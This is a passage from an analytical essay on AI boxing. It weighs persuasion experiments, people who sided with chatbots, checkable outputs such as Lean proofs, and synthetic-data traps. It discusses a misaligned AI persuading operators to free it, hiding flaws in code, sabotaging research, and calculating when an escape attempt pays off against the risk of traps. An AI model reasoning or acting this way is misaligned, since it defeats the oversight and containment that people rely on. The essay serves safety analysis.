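The persuasive effects shrink over time. In the 2025 trial, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had met debaters, canvassers or AI five to ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This decay matters a great deal for political campaigns but less for boxing an AI, because an operator needs to open the box only once.

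### Opinions and actions

Letting an AI out of its box is an action, and an AI that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at changing what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Supplying facts, the best method for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight methods for getting signatures.

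The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it changed behaviour mainly among those who already did. If this also applies to boxed AIs, an operator who already half believes that the AI deserves its freedom is a greater risk than one who has never considered it. Screening operators for such sympathies would then reduce the risk more than teaching them to rebut arguments.

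AI can also persuade people to give money. In the last of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

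These AIs were open about what they wanted, unlike a misaligned AI trying to get out. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim, such as steering people towards a risky investment fund. Their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, finance or health. The researchers told some versions of the model to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, and gave others only the aim and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read cards slanted in the same direction.

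On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use one, and 8.8% when it was not. Both versions moved people more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Explicit manipulation helped somewhat in finance. In health, the version without such instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. A reviewer who reads an operator's transcripts looking for threats and guilt would therefore miss much of the persuasion that works, which lowers d, the chance that a failed attempt gives the AI away.

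*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, but that a later correction reversed the damage. The effect of the correction favours people trying to keep an AI boxed, because a project could make an operator who wants to open the box hear the case against opening it first.

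### From a survey to a box

None of the participants in these trials was guarding anything. Those who changed their opinion about a policy risked nothing, and the donors risked a pound at most. An operator who opens a box disobeys orders, probably loses their job and may believe that the AI could kill everyone. This is the largest difference between the trials and a real box, and researchers can't remove it because ethics rules prevent them from testing persuasion at such stakes.

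Operators would also have forewarning and training. The people who met the debaters and the AI did not know which they were talking to, but an operator would know that the text came from an AI that might be trying to manipulate its reader. The quiz takers who caught Claude out trusted it less afterward, which suggests that this knowledge would help. But a label alone may not be enough, because in earlier experiments, marking messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. It is unknown whether people can learn to resist, because only the persuaders were coached in these trials.

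Longer contact may favour the AI. The trials lasted minutes, but an operator might talk to the AI every day for a year. The effects of repeated conversations could add up, or the operator could tire of the AI's habits, as the quiz takers seem to have done. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question open.

Even a trial with realistic stakes would report an average, while the safety of a box depends on rare events. Suppose that operators' readiness to open it follows a bell curve, and that only those more than k standard deviations above the mean would do so. If the AI shifts everyone towards release by δ standard deviations, the share who open the box is

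1 − Φ(k − δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With k = 3 and no persuasion, the share is 0.13%. A shift of half a standard deviation raises it to 0.62%. The AI has made a release almost five times as likely, and more than 99 operators in 100 still refuse. Nobody knows whether readiness to free an AI follows such a curve, but the example shows how a modest average effect can be both a large relative increase in risk and a small absolute one.

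### People who took the AI's side

A few people have acted on an AI's behalf, or wanted to, outside experiments. In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model, to test it for hateful language. The conversations convinced him that it was a person. He argued this in a document for Google's executives and invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. The Washington Post published his story in June 2022. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

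Lemoine's work was close to an operator's, since he read a model's output to judge whether it was safe. He broke his employer's rules for the model's sake and lost his job. LaMDA was much weaker than the models in the trials and showed no sign of pursuing a plan. But he did not set it free, and the colleagues who reviewed his evidence were not convinced.

In January 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed AI boxes for years, described several days of conversation with a chatbot playing an ideal girlfriend. The contributor understood how language models work and had looked down on them, but within days was in love with the persona, thinking about how to extend its abilities, and debating with it whether containing it was ethical. The contributor concluded that if it had been a real AGI, they might have been helpless to resist letting it out. This was an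 account of feelings, and the contributor never had to decide whether to release an AI, but neither technical knowledge nor familiarity with the boxing argument gave much protection.

More people took a model's side in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Many of the protesters just wanted a product back, and there is no sign that GPT-4o organised the campaign. Other users that year published prompts, written with ChatGPT, meant to bring up the same persona in other people's chatbots.

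These people are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions who use chatbots every week, so the cases are evidence about the most susceptible users, not typical ones. They also involve emotional attachment, which the trials barely measured. Lemoine and the LessWrong author came to care about what they were talking to over days or months, rather than losing an argument about policy. A project could replace its operators often, before they grow attached to the AI. But the more operators it uses, the more likely it is to pick someone who would open the box anyway.

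## Whether an AI weak enough to box can be useful

Boxing may work on an AI that rarely or never persuades its operators to let it out. Whether such an AI is worth building depends on what it could accomplish, which Yudkowsky's critics dispute much more than item 36 itself.

### What the critics accept

In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their ratings of Yudkowsky's arguments. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists item 36 among the nine items they agreed with most, and it was one of three on which nobody left a comment.

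Silence is hard to interpret, and according to the survey, people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it. Some of the eight were also rating a one-sentence summary. For item 36, it gave the modest reading, that only relatively weak AGIs can be contained because the operators are not secure systems. The strong reading also depends on the claim in items 5 to 7 that weak AIs cannot stop others from building dangerous ones. The team was much less willing to agree with those items. Item 6, on the need for a pivotal act, was among the four items with the most disagreement, and the team was split on items 5 and 7. One person agreed with item 5 because a weak system "doesn't end the risk period", while another thought narrow AI could help people cooperate.

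These were the personal views of eight people at one company, but they show that someone can believe a strong AI would get past its operators and still think boxing is worthwhile.

Mowshowitz agrees with item 36 and goes further. He thinks the only way to keep a sufficiently strong AGI in a box is to have no contact with its output, and he isn't sure even that would work. But he expects the argument to persuade nobody new. In his comments on item 10, he says he is very confident that an AI much smarter than humans could get its readers to do what it wants, and that it seems unwise to explain why. Because he withholds his reasons, sceptics have little to evaluate, and the same is true of the AI-box experiment, whose logs are secret.

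Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published the best-known reply to the list two weeks after it appeared. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of the future if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. His disagreements concern the weaker AIs that would come first.

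### Help short of a pivotal act

Boxing is useful only if an AI becomes worth building before it is capable enough to get past its operators. Christiano argues that AI becomes worth building at a lower level of capability than Yudkowsky thinks, and that the abilities people want from it may well arrive before the ability to manipulate people.

On the first point, he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. AIs could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly what a misaligned AI would do, and by using up the "free energy", the easy opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. None of these steps has to be decisive on its own. He adds that a laboratory powerful enough to impose a pivotal act could impose anything else it liked, so governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence.

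Christiano has aligned AIs in mind here, but the purpose of a box is to get help from an AI that may be misaligned, so his argument only partly applies. A misaligned AI could sabotage the alignment research it was asked to do. But it could serve as a demonstration without cooperating, since operators who caught it trying to manipulate them could show legislators the evidence.

Yudkowsky answers that none of this stops the next developer. In item 26 he says that if DeepMind discovered that its AI was planning to kill everyone and refused to run it, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world two years later. One of the DeepMind respondents objected that conclusive proof of such a plan would dramatically change the global conversation about AI risk. So part of the disagreement about P is about politics. Christiano says the response to COVID lowered his confidence that people rise to a challenge,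 but he still thinks a political agreement to restrict powerful computers is more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call for an international halt to superintelligence development, and an AI too weak to burn all GPUs might still help bring one about.

On the second point, Christiano thinks an AI with a roughly human mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion at around the same time, in either order. He gives several reasons to expect research to come first. Developers train AIs mainly for research and give them tools designed for it. Many AIs can work together on a research project, while a single AI often has to do the persuading. He also suspects, "very weakly", that AIs will be relatively better at research because evolution never prepared humans for research. The same evolutionary argument appears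 in the debate about superpersuasion, and here it supports boxing.

Events since then have favoured him so far. The DeepMind survey's author later judged that manipulation was lagging a bit behind usefulness for alignment work, but warned that this could change. By 2026, AI was solving research problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve, while its lead over the best human persuaders in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues was moderate. Mathematical ability and persuasiveness aren't measured on comparable scales, and nobody had trained those models to get out of a box. Still, an AI can advance mathematics without being irresistible in conversation.

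Christiano also wrote in 2022 that he thought developers would get there by training AIs on small tasks with quick feedback and combining the resulting skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. Developers now use AI to write software and do research in roughly this way. This approach gives them a long series of AIs that are useful and, as far as anyone can tell, safe to work with.

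A long series of safe models is weaker evidence that the next one will be safe than it seems, because an AI slightly below M causes no more escapes than one far below it, so the record would look the same until the first escape. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) says the difficulty is in stopping at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than humans.

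Even a project that managed to stop there would have limited time. Suppose its AI improves at a rate of g per year, and its nearest rival is L years behind and improving just as fast. The project reaches P, stops a little short of M, and puts its boxed AI to work. The rival then reaches M

L + (M − P)/g

years after the project reached P. If the step from P to M takes a year and the rival is six months behind, the boxed AI has eighteen months in which to make the rival's AI safe or persuade people to stop it. Faster progress shortens this, and the boxed AI's own research might speed up the rival if it leaks. Christiano accepts that AI will accelerate work on capabilities as well as on alignment. He concludes only that Yudkowsky is wrong to expect self-improvement to carry AI into the lethal range before it has helped much with alignment.

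### Answers that anyone can check

Operators can use some of an AI's answers without trusting the AI, by checking them. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Mowshowitz gives the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who could judge whether a proof was valid even if he could never have found it.

In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. Lean is a program that reads proofs written in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026).

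This suggests a box in which nobody reads anything the AI writes. People write a theorem in Lean's language and give it to the AI, which sends a proposed proof to Lean. The operators see only whether Lean accepts it. If Lean works as intended, then for a theorem s and any text π whatever:

- if Lean accepts π as a proof of s, then s follows from the axioms.

The words "any text whatever" matter because one message in a million could work on an operator. The proof checker Lean has no equivalent weakness unless its code has a bug, so it is much closer to a secure system.

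The channel is also very narrow. Over a hundred theorems, the operators receive a hundred yes-or-no answers, which carry at most 100 bits, or about 21 characters of text using 26 letters and a space. The AI can't choose those bits freely, because it can withhold a proof it has found but can't get a false statement accepted. It might signal by answering quickly or slowly, but the operators could prevent this by releasing all the results at a fixed hour. Mowshowitz is confident that an AI could manipulate its readers, but he grants that limiting bandwidth could greatly raise the capability it would need.

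An AI might still find a bug in Lean and use it to pass off a false theorem or take over the computer, though a second checker written by other people would make it harder to pass off a false theorem. A more ordinary danger is that the theorem doesn't mean what the people who wrote it think. For example, Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a carelessly written statement about division can be true for a reason unrelated to the question. Mathematicians will also want to read the proofs, and once they do, the AI has a much wider channel, because it chooses the route of the argument and the names of everything in it.

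The bigger difficulty is putting the theorems to use. A proof can show that a program never lets an outsider read its memory. With enough such proofs, people could make their computers much harder for a rival's AI to break into. That might be very useful, but it wouldn't stop the rival from building the AI or protect anyone the AI persuaded. People also can't just ask for a proof that a new AI is safe, because nobody knows how to express "this AI will not harm people" mathematically. Much of the work in alignment is working out what to prove.

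Yudkowsky generalises this objection in item 30, which appears in both the original and MIRI's edition. He argues that a plan people could not have made themselves must rely on something the AI knows and they do not, so they cannot work out all its effects. An AI whose plans they could fully understand would be "much weaker than humans in that domain". He concludes that humans cannot check any output powerful enough to save the world.

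The proofs of 2026 refute the middle step as a general claim, since the AI that wrote them was far from weak at mathematics. But they don't show that people can check plans that have to work in the world. Lean can verify a proof without any information about biology or politics, but no program can verify the consequences of releasing a new microbe. The important claim is therefore the conclusion that no set of checkable outputs would be enough. Mowshowitz finds it highly plausible but remains unconvinced. He also says he probably wouldn't discuss a counterexample in public if he had one, so the lack of published counterexamples is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems.

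Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation". This is true of many things a boxed AI might supply. If it reports a flaw in a program, for example, an engineer can reproduce the flaw in an afternoon. But confirming that a flaw exists is easier than confirming that none remains, and a misaligned AI asked to write a program could hide one in it. Christiano's list of open problems in alignment includes an AI that tampers with its sensors in ways people couldn't recognise even after a very long examination. Developers could limit themselves to questions where they can recognise a bad answer, but they would then have to give up some of the help they most wanted.

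### An AI that knows nothing about people

Developers could restrict the information the AI receives, instead of its outputs, so that it never learns how to manipulate people.

Under item 10, Yudkowsky writes that a much smarter AI is especially likely to get past the people who read its output if its developers trained it on Internet text instead of "somehow keeping it ignorant" of what lies behind its code and its training. He seems to accept that ignorance would help, but he doesn't expect developers to keep an AI ignorant.

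The blogger Noosphere89 (2024) argues in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* that developers could control what an AI believes about the world by training it on synthetic data, meaning data they generate for the purpose. They could give the AI subtly false beliefs. It might believe that a patched software vulnerability still exists, or that some company makes any protein a customer orders without checking. The developers would plant opportunities to seize power and watch for an AI that took one. Noosphere89 argues that it would be "likely orders of magnitude more difficult" for the AI to deceive people who had trained it on false information about themselves.

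Such traps could work without catching anything. Suppose a misaligned AI would gain G by escaping, would lose C if its makers caught it trying, and thinks there is a probability q that a given opportunity is a trap. If real opportunities always succeed, it does better on average by trying only when

(1 − q)G > qC, or equivalently q < G/(G + C)

If an AI has as much to lose as to gain from trying to escape, it holds back once it thinks more than half of its opportunities are traps. If escape is worth nine times what it would lose, it holds back only once it thinks more than 90% are traps. An AI that expects its makers to shut it down or retrain it anyway has little to lose, so it might try to escape even if it sees only a small chance that the opportunity is real.

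All of this depends on the AI being unable to tell a trap from a real opportunity. Noosphere89 says the traps would be practically indistinguishable from the real world. Yudkowsky would doubt that they could fool an AI much smarter than their designers, because such an AI might notice one inconsistency and behave well whenever it saw others like it. Testing whether an AI would deceive people also requires a simulated world with people to deceive, and an AI that practises on them learns how people react. Keeping the AI completely ignorant of people would protect the operators better but would make this test impossible.

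For some purposes, an AI wouldn't need to know about people. MIRI's version of the list opens with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. A theorem prover could perhaps learn similarly, using Lean to check its proofs. Such an AI would have a narrow output channel and almost no information about its operators. It might still infer something from the theorems it was given and the design of its software, but it is hard to see how it could learn what would move a particular operator. It would also be useless for most of what people now ask of AI.

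That last point is a serious obstacle. Noosphere89, who also posts as Sharmake, believes that narrower systems can do many tasks once thought to require general intelligence, but fears that economic incentives work against building them. An AI learns about people from the same text it uses to learn science, programming languages and how to understand a request. A developer who trained without that text would have to catch up with competitors who used it.

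### What developers do now

The leading AI companies build models to release them to the public, and developers connect many models to the Internet so that they can act on their users' behalf. Confinement therefore applies mainly before release. Some researchers still hope to get useful work from AIs they do not trust.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the Internet. OpenAI has since removed live Internet access from its frontier training. Its strongest models continually test the containment, and it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The lapse was in the technical barrier, so it does not support Yudkowsky's claim about human operators, but it does show that the isolated computer he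 takes for granted in item 36 is hard to provide at a company that trains many models at once.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed that claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published that October. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training, so a stronger barrier would not have changed its judgement. That fits Yudkowsky's view that people are safe from weak AIs because those AIs are weak. It also fits Christiano's view that AI becomes useful well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, since developers were already relying on such models for much of their work. METR was not confident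 that its methods would detect a higher risk, and a project that meant to stop just short of M would need methods that could do so.
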